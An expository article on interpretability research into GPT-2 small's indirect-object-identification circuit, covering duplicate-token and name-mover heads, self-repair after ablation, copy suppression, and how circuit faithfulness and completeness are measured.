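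The token signal must then come from somewhere else. The simplest source is the second "John" itself, since the S-inhibition heads attend to it and its residual stream starts with the vector for "John". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes duplicate-token heads as writing both the position and the identity of the repeated name. They may write both, but the patching result is evidence only that the model uses the position.

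### Removing each group

The two groups are not simply backups for each other. Running alone, as in the test of the S-inhibition heads, the circuit gave a logit difference of about 3.1. Wang and colleagues removed whole groups from it, with these effects:

| Group removed | Logit difference | With one head of the group left in |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | 0.60 | 1.90 with 0.1; 1.66 with 0.10; 1.05 with 3.0 |
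| Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 0.97 | 2.12 with 5.5; 1.46 with 6.9 |
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | 1.31 | 2.28 with 4.11; 1.75 with 2.2 |

Removing either the duplicate-token heads or the induction heads made a sizeable difference, so neither group can do the job alone. These effects were measured in the circuit in isolation, and other heads in the full model may make up for some of the loss.

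### What "position" turned out to mean

Wang and colleagues didn't know what the position signal was. When they patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with extra text at the start, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), so absolute position didn't matter. They expected the signal to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name.

Kissane and colleagues found that the signal is simpler and mostly records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. When they removed the layer 5 features at S2 one at a time, three of the removals each lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. All three features respond to repeated tokens, two when the earlier occurrence came before "and"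 and one when it came after.

They then tested the idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from a prompt that had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of zeroing those outputs. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

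The first result is evidence against distance as the main signal, because the extra text changed the distance. The second shows that being the first or second name isn't enough either. The role of the joining word may matter more than the exact word, since "plus" preserved 68%. Every IOI template joins the two names with "and", so testing on the original prompts couldn't separate these possibilities.

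The same analysis suggests that the name "S-inhibition head" is incomplete, because the signal through such a head can also increase attention to a name. Kissane and colleagues followed the signal from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name-mover head 9.9. When the repeated name came after "and", the signal reduced attention to that name, as the label suggests. When the repeated name came before "and", the signal increased attention to the name after "and", which was then the right answer. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in these attention scores over 100 prompts.

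The patch covered only layers 5 and 6, so it tested the part of the signal that comes through the induction heads and left the outputs of heads 0.1 and 3.0 unchanged. Head 0.1 could not read this signal from the first "John" because it is in the first layer, where the residual stream at "John" holds only a vector for the token and one for its position, and neither shows which side of "and" the name is on. It could still pass on the position or the fact that the name is a repeat. Head 3.0 can read context that earlier layers have added, and Kissane and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 that responds to repeated tokens whose earlier occurrence was next to "and" or "or".

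### The checks that nobody had time for

Apart from path patching, the evidence for duplicate-token heads comes from their attention on repeated random tokens. Wang and colleagues scored this in the same way as prefix matching, with $N$ = 100, except that the target is the token's own earlier occurrence and not the token after it:

$$\text{duplicate score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\;i-N}$$

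Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three highest-scoring heads in the model, but head 0.10 did not stand out. On web text, head 0.10 mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

A head that always looked back 100 tokens would also score well, because the earlier occurrence is always exactly that far back. Repeated tokens are much closer together in IOI prompts, so this explanation is unlikely for heads 0.1 and 3.0. But neither experiment shows how the heads find a match. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time to check whether the query-key matrix detects identical tokens and whether the output-value matrix copies position.

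For a head in the first layer, the first check is fairly simple: test whether pairs of identical tokens get high scores, as in the matching test for induction heads in small models. The result would be less exact for head 3.0, because three layers have changed the vectors before they reach it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ran a similar check on the negative name-mover head 10.7. It put ordinary token vectors on both sides of the query-key matrix to see whether 10.7 merely matches identical tokens, and concluded that the head does more than that. A duplicate-token head ought to pass this test, but there seems to be no published result for 0.1, 0.10 or 3.0.

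The output-value check matters because when a duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first, it reads a token that the second position already has. Any new information must be the match itself, the position of the first "John" or the context around it.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, come closest to this check. They split head 3.0's output-value matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction. Two components were linked to the S-inhibition heads' values far more strongly than the rest. They then added vectors from the plane of those two directions to the residual stream at one of the first two names, just before the S-inhibition heads. This changed which name head 9.9 avoided. Other components and random heads had no such effect.

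The experiment shows that later heads use what head 3.0 writes in those directions. It doesn't show that head 3.0 copies a position, because a signal that only marks a token as repeated could have the same effect. Also, the experiment intervened at the names in the first clause, but in the circuit head 3.0 acts at S2.

The evidence for position is clearer one step later, at the S-inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of S-inhibition head 8.10 with a multiple of a single direction from its weights. This let them steer the attention of name-mover head 9.9 away from either the first or the second name, regardless of which was repeated. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) likewise found that the signals between heads on IOI prompts are often concentrated in a few directions of the heads' weight matrices.

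Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) searched the weights more broadly in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They measured how much the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to overlaps with the space that a later head reads from. The link from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads was not among the 20 largest overlaps between outputs and values. This is weak evidence against the link, because GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and the measure counts all 64 dimensions equally. Two random spaces of this size would score about 5.3 out of 64, and also sharing two directions exactly would raise the score only to about 7. A channel as narrow as the one Merullo and colleagues describe could therefore easily go unnoticed.

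Wang and colleagues also left out a weight analysis of the induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues did part of it and found a large overlap between what previous-token head 4.11 writes and what induction heads read through their keys. But 4.11 also overlaps strongly with the keys of many other heads. Merullo and colleagues looked for a narrow channel between previous-token and induction heads and didn't find one.

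### Which heads belong in the group?

Later studies agree on head 3.0 but not on the other two. They also point to a head that is missing from the original circuit, 0.5:

| Head | Evidence on IOI prompts | Repeated random tokens | Ten features most closely tied to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Acts through S-inhibition values | Among the top three | The first six all concern the word "of" |
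| 0.10 | Acts through S-inhibition keys | Does not stand out | No duplicate-token role reported |
| 3.0 | Acts through S-inhibition values | Among the top three | Eight of ten detect duplicates |
| 0.5 | Not in the circuit | Highest score | Nine of ten detect duplicates |

The feature counts come from Kissane and colleagues, and the score for head 0.5 comes from Yamagiwa and colleagues, who replaced head 0.10 with 0.5 when they repeated the random-token test. The two studies used different methods, so there is good reason to call 0.5 a duplicate-token head based on its behaviour. This doesn't establish that it contributes to IOI, because a head can detect duplicates without any later head using the result on these prompts.

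The "of" features don't rule out duplicate detection in head 0.1. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads do more than one job, and warn that looking at only ten features can miss a head's less prominent roles. Their autoencoder for the first layer reproduced IOI behaviour poorly, so they couldn't trace what head 0.1 does on IOI prompts.

There is a little evidence from other tasks. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that head 0.1 also matters when GPT-2 small continues a sequence such as a list of numbers. The paper infers that 0.1 probably detects repeated patterns in general, because the head had no noticeable effect tied to the members of the sequence and the prompts contained a lot of other repetition. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) found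 that head 3.0 attends about equally to the two names when both repeat, as expected of a head that detects repetition and not grammatical subjects.

Merullo and colleagues tested the position signal on longer lists. Their prompts name several objects, then repeat all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. They raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86% by setting three components of the S-inhibition heads to match the right answer's place in the list. They had to know that place in advance, so the result shows what the signal can represent, not how well the model sets it on its own. With about nine or ten objects, the regions that pointed to each place became small and began to break up, and the intervention helped less.

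## Why does the model still answer when its name-mover heads are disabled?

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Those heads normally contribute most to the answer, so other parts of the model must have made up nearly all of the loss. Part of the recovery came from later heads that copied the right name more strongly, and part came from two heads that normally lower that name's score but now lowered it much less. Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair and have since found it in many other models. They disagree about whether later components take over the disabled heads' function or just respond to their input as they always do.

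### Eight heads that had seemed minor

Wang and colleagues disabled the name-mover heads and repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits. Heads that had contributed a little before were now the main contributors. They kept the eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, and named them backup name-mover heads. They describe the choice as arbitrary and say a different one wouldn't change the circuit's behaviour much.

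In the intact model, these eight heads don't behave alike:

| Heads | Normal behaviour on IOI prompts |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend and write much as name-mover heads do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the repeated name and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name |

The paper's main text describes head 9.7 as copying the repeated name, while its appendix describes the head as writing negatively.

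Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be responding to the disabling of the name-mover heads. They are in the same layer as name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9, and heads in one layer can't read each other's output. Their output at the last token is therefore the same whether or not the name-mover heads are disabled. Their measured effect can change only because something later in the model treats that output differently.

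### Two heads that lower the right answer

The negative name-mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' output-value matrices and repeated the copying test, the heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. They guessed that such heads make the prediction less confident because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. After the name-mover heads were disabled, both negative heads worked less strongly against the right name, and 10.7 even shifted the prediction towards it.

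*Copy Suppression* explains this by looking at what 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Take the prompt "All's fair in love and". The process has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token is one already in the text, here "love".
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to the token that the model is currently predicting, "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

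The researchers checked the second and third steps in the weights. They gave the query side the final matrix's vector for one token, as if the model were predicting that token, and the key side the ordinary vectors of all tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token got the highest attention score. When the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose output scores it lowered most for 84.7% of tokens. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

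They then removed everything from the head except this mechanism. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit, and they did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. The rest they replaced with averages. To score the result they used KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero if the two are identical:

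$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced head}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect averaged out}}}$$

The reduced head explained 76.9% of the effect. For example, if averaging out the whole direct effect moved the predictions by 0.100, using the reduced head would move them by 0.023.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure, and the same reduced head explains only 45% when measured by the average absolute change in loss. Parts of the procedure also recover more than half of the effect for many other heads in the last layers, although head 10.7 scores highest. I therefore treat 76.9% as good evidence that copy suppression is the main function of head 10.7, but not as a precise share of what the head does.

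On an IOI prompt, the name-mover heads in layer 9 make the model predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. When the layer 9 heads are disabled, 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress, which explains why its negative effect shrinks towards zero. The effect could even change sign because the damaged model begins to predict "John" at that point and 10.7 suppresses "John" instead, but this is a conjecture.

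### A small example with invented numbers

The table gives each group's direct contribution to the logit difference, with values chosen to resemble the published results:

| | Intact model | Name-mover heads removed, all else held fixed | Name-mover heads removed, later heads free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads | +3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative name-mover heads | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Backup name-mover heads | +0.3 | +0.3 | +2.0 |
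| Everything else | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Logit difference | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 |

The removed heads contributed 3.0 to the logit difference, but removing them lowers it by only 0.2, so later components make up the other 2.8. Of this, 1.1 (39%) comes from the negative heads, which stop subtracting from the logit difference but add nothing in favour of "Mary".

*Copy Suppression* gives the same figure, 39%, for the negative heads' share of self-repair on real IOI prompts. The rest came from heads that work differently. When a name-mover head copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name-mover head reverses both changes, and each reversal favours the right answer.

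It is still unclear what the backup heads respond to. Most of them behaved much as before when the researchers removed from their queries the part of the name-mover heads' output that raises Mary's logit, so they must depend on something else that the name-mover heads write. The negative heads also depend on it to some extent, so even their behaviour is not pure copy suppression.

### Self-repair outside the IOI task

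*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the replacement's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, which includes the responses of all later components.

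In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer should also break whatever depends on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they provided almost all of it.

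Whole layers are large things to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and tested them on the kind of text the models had been trained on. They define self-repair as the actual change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

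If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many late heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. When the same head was disabled, later components might compensate for almost none of the loss on one token and overcompensate on another, where the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of this self-repair.

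One mechanism they found works like copy suppression, but in individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0, and self-repair is 0.7. A few neurons often accounted for much of an MLP layer's self-repair, but the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

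### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair needs no later head or neuron at all. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything still in the stream counts for more. If a head in the last layer affects nothing else, the change in the right token's logit is:

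$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss from removing the head.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. Across many layers, rescaling amounted to about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

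This kind of repair is a by-product of putting the model in a state that no real text would produce, and is unrelated to robustness. Rushing and Nanda suspect that more self-repair may have similar explanations.

### Was it dropout?

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero so that the network can't depend too much on any one part. This is plausible, since a head that can fill in for another would be useful during such training.

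But the Chinchilla model was trained without any dropout and still showed self-repair. The Pythia models, also trained without dropout, show both self-repair and a weaker form of copy suppression. McGrath and colleagues say that their result disproves the hypothesis. It does show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still have made GPT-2's backup heads stronger. Settling that would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

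A related effect in undamaged models, if anything, points the other way. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout blocks in those two architectures may be the reason, but the comparison can't establish this because the seven families differ in many other ways.

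If a model was trained without dropout, it is harder to explain why it would learn to withstand damage that never happens in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would reward robustness as dropout does. Rushing and Nanda prefer what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. Without that head, the signal is missing, so a later head does the job.

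Some evidence from GPT-2 small supports this. On general text, backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing has been disabled. They also begin to do so on IOI prompts if they receive the residual stream that the name-mover heads normally read. As evidence against it, Rushing and Nanda observe informally that the model doesn't seem to compensate for disabled previous-token heads and induction heads.

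### Compensation as a fixed slope

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that self-repair does have a single explanation, a mechanism that is already active before any component is disabled. They propose that some later components, which they call counterweights, oppose an earlier component in proportion to its signal. Removing that signal also removes the opposition, which looks like compensation to an experimenter who measures only before and after the ablation.

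An ordinary ablation can't test this, because it gives only one point. A head that switches on when the signal is lost and a head that responds in proportion to the signal might look the same once the signal has gone. To separate them, Ahmad and colleagues vary the signal by degrees. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers and set a component's activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta,$$

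where $m$ is the midpoint of its values on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus its own. At $\lambda = 1$ the component has its normal value, at $\lambda = 0$ it favours neither answer, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the partner prompt. They call $\lambda$ the dose.

At each dose they measure the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$, which is how much the right answer's lead shrinks when $r$ takes the value it would have on the partner prompt. The theory predicts a straight line:

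$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$, so it contributes more as the earlier signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. A head that switched on only after a large loss of signal would instead give a flat line followed by a rise.

Zero ablation and mean ablation are also doses on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. Suppose a component has the value 4 on one prompt and 2 on its partner, so that $m$ = 3 and $\Delta$ = −2. Setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda$ = −3. This pushes the component well past the value that favours the opposite answer, rather than just removing the signal.

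Most of the paper's evidence comes from four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judging whether statements are true or false. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two MLP neurons that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had chosen components that write words such as "true" and "false", so the share of negative slopes is weak evidence about models in general. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. However, the two studies used different methods. Removing a head shortens the residual stream, but exchanging one normal activation for another may not.

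### Swapping heads 9.6 and 9.9 by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues used the IOI circuit for a test on components that other researchers had chosen. They paired each prompt with a copy in which the two names were swapped, which also changes the right answer. They then moved the outputs of name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 25%, 50%, 75%, 100%, 200%, 300% or 400% of the way to their values on the partner prompt, using 300 pairs for each distance.

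Ten of the heads Ahmad and colleagues examined are in layers 10 and 11, where they can read what 9.6 and 9.9 write. The theory predicts straight lines for these. Another ten are in layer 8 or earlier, so their outputs can't change when 9.6 and 9.9 do, and their slopes should be zero. Their effect on the prediction could still change, because it passes through later layers. They left out 9.0 and 9.7, which are in the same layer as the swapped heads.

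| Later head | Role | Slope $\gamma_r$ | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Labelled backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name-mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
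| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

Seven of the ten passed, all of them counterweights. To pass, the slope had to be reliably different from zero and the fit could not need a dominant curved term. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the roles to Wang and colleagues, but head 11.6 is not one of the original eight backup heads.

The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, also predicted the results at ½ and −½ well. Only two of the 40 predictions missed by more than two standard errors, both for head 10.7. Beyond $\lambda$ = −1 most of the responses levelled off, so the law holds only between the two prompts' own values.

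Heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded. Head 11.10's response followed a curve, and Ahmad and colleagues suspected the cause was that it reads the name-mover heads largely through 10.7, which was also changing. When they swapped 10.7 together with 9.6 and 9.9, the curve became nearly straight, and a straight line explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%.

None of the earlier heads had a reliable slope. This control is weaker than it sounds because it depends heavily on the measurements at the normal dose. Without those measurements, earlier head 8.10 passes the test and two of the later heads fail. With different reference values, all ten later heads pass, but the predictions at the intermediate doses are less accurate.

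The evidence for counterweights is strongest for head 10.7, whose slope is seven times the next largest. For that head, the theory quantifies what *Copy Suppression* had already described. The evidence is weaker for the backup heads. The slopes of 10.1 and 10.6, two of the four backup heads that most resemble name-mover heads, are too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment also swapped two name-mover heads, whereas Wang and colleagues disabled three, so it doesn't directly reproduce the 5% result.

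A straight line rules out a sudden switch within the range tested, but it doesn't rule out backup heads taking over a job. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, a later head could copy the name more strongly in proportion to how weak the "job done" signal is, which would also give a straight line with a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their data don't favour a line over other smooth curves. In the true-or-false experiments, a quadratic curve predicted the intermediate doses considerably better than a line. The paper does establish that much of the response is gradual and begins with small changes to the signal.

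### When an ablation shows no effect

If disabling a head barely changes the model's output, the head may do nothing on those prompts, or later components may have compensated for its loss. For a head that writes to the logits, comparing its direct effect, measured by path patching, with its total effect can distinguish these cases. In the example with invented numbers, the name-mover heads have a direct effect of 3.0 and a total effect of 0.2, which shows that later components compensated for most of the loss. The comparison doesn't work for heads that act through other heads, such as duplicate-token heads, because they have little direct effect on the logits even when they matter.

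What replaces a head's output also matters. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which disturbs the magnitude of the residual stream most, and suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed. Mean ablation can be erratic too, as measured on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. It put 8% of prompt pairs outside the range between the two normal values for head 9.9 but 40% for head 9.6, so the same procedure amounts to a different intervention on each head.

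Ablation is still useful for finding circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that the search only has to distinguish important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head will often still stand out after partial repair. Self-repair is more likely to mislead researchers about borderline heads and about how components rank. McGrath and colleagues warn that a model may compensate best for its more important components, in which case ranking by ablation damage would place some of them too low.

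## How much of the behaviour does the name-prediction circuit explain?

When Wang and colleagues fixed all attention outputs outside their 26-head circuit at average values, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its preference for the right name. This is a good result, but the figure is an average over one family of prompts and changes with the method of ablation, so it doesn't measure the share of the mechanism that the circuit explains. A circuit with half as many heads did at least as well. In later tests, the circuit usually gave the right name even on the rare prompts where the full model gave the wrong one.

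### Three criteria for a circuit

Let $F(M)$ be the whole model's average logit difference on IOI prompts, and $F(C)$ the average when only the circuit $C$ works normally. Let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit after the removal of a set of heads $K$. Wang and colleagues use three scores:

$$\text{faithfulness gap} = |F(M) - F(C)|$$

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

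$$\text{minimality}(v, K) = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so the gap is small. It is complete if the two also perform about equally well after the same heads are removed from both, meaning the incompleteness score is small for every set $K$ of the circuit's heads. It is minimal if every head contributes to its performance, meaning that for every head $v$ some $K$ gives a high minimality score.

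The model's logit difference is 3.56. The circuit's is 0.46 lower, at 3.10, or 87% of the model's. Some of that performance came from outside the 26 heads, because the MLPs kept running and the averages preserved each template's grammar.

Every head passed the minimality test with a score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Duplicate-token head 0.1 scored highest, at 37%, and backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 scored lowest, at about 1%. The test is lenient because researchers can choose whichever set $K$ of other heads to remove first makes a head look important, and because the score is an absolute value, which ignores whether removing the head raises or lowers the logit difference. For example, with name-mover heads 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. This change counts in favour of keeping 9.6, even though the circuit did better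 without it. The table of these results gives a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Faithful but incomplete

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so nobody can check completeness for all of them. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each class of heads, and every incompleteness score was small. They then searched for bad cases by building up $K$ one head at a time, each time taking the best of ten randomly drawn candidates. This greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.)

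A circuit can be faithful and still fail this badly, because faithfulness compares it with the model only when both are undamaged. Suppose that the model has two routes to the answer, each of them sufficient, and that the circuit includes only one. With invented numbers:

| | Whole model | Circuit alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| The circuit's route removed | 3.3 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

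After the heads are removed, the full model can still use its other route, while the circuit has no route left. Backup heads are a known example of this redundancy, so Wang and colleagues included them in the circuit. The greedy search suggests that more redundancy remains outside the circuit, but doesn't show what it consists of. One of the sets it found contains a negative name-mover head, an induction head and both previous-token heads, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret such mixtures.

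They also built a smaller circuit for comparison, with 13 heads: the name-mover, S-inhibition and previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

The smaller circuit can come closer to the model because the effects of its omissions cancel out. Removing the two negative name-mover heads from the full circuit raises the logit difference to 4.07. Then removing a "fuzzy" induction head lowers it to 3.83 (head 5.8) or 3.33 (head 5.9). A circuit that leaves out heads of both kinds can end up near the model's 3.56 without working as the model does.

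The completeness tests did distinguish the two circuits. After random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, the full circuit stayed close to the model, while the smaller circuit did much worse. With sets chosen by greedy search, however, both circuits differed from the model by similarly large amounts. The 13 extra heads therefore help the circuit match the model after ordinary removals, but not in the worst cases.

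### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. Several choices that seem like technical details changed the score.

One choice is whether to ablate heads or connections. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit with specific connections, such as the one from the S-inhibition heads to the name-mover heads' queries. But their faithfulness test ablates whole heads, so any two heads in the circuit can still communicate, whether or not the explanation links them. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. With each head also restricted to its stated position, the median was well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues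 find this concerning because this version of the test is closest to what Wang and colleagues claim.

The score was also lower when the replacement values came from single prompts instead of averages, although the difference was not statistically significant for connections. It was lower, too, when heads outside the circuit were ablated at every position and the circuit's own heads were left active at every position. The score was higher when the repeated name came first, and it rose with the number of reference prompts used for each average.

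The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3 on one prompt, and the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1 on another. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.25 gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating percentages first.

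Averaging first also hides the variation between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, give exact figures for the effect of the replacement values. They adjust for what the model can do with no circuit at all:

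$$\text{normalised faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $F(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference with everything ablated. The 26-head circuit scored 0.956 when the ablated activations were replaced with averages over three-name prompts, 0.644 with values from a single three-name prompt, and 0.906 with constants trained to keep the model's output as normal as possible.

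No single setting is correct, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. When activations outside the circuit are replaced with their averages over three-name prompts, the test covers only how the model chooses between names. When they are replaced with zeros, the circuit must also work out that the next word is a name. Miller and colleagues recommend testing connections if the explanation specifies them, and stating exactly which task the circuit should perform.

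A percentage also means little without a baseline, because arbitrary sets of components might score nearly as well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with a statistical test. A researcher states a null hypothesis, such as that the circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits, then draws random circuits, scores them and checks whether the null hypothesis can be rejected. The paper has tests for three ideals: that the circuit preserves the model's performance, that it contains all the information critical to the task, and that it is as small as possible. It also has more flexible tests that let researchers choose the comparison. That choice matters because almost any sensible circuit would beat random ones that lack a path from the names to the output.

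### What automated searches find

Wang and colleagues found their heads by hand. If a program that knows nothing about names or duplicates arrived at the same circuit, that would be good evidence for it. Several such programs exist, and Zhang and colleagues ran three of them on IOI in GPT-2 small:

- ACDC (2023) tries removing one connection at a time. It leaves the connection out if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold.
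- EAP-IG (2024) uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, then builds a circuit from those with the largest estimates.
- Edge Pruning (2024) gives every connection an adjustable gate and trains the gates to keep the predictions the same while closing as many as possible.

In these runs, the target for all three was the model's full set of next-token probabilities, including where the model is wrong. The table gives normalised faithfulness under two kinds of ablation.

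| Circuit | Size | Averages | Single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 |
| Edge Pruning, three runs | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 |

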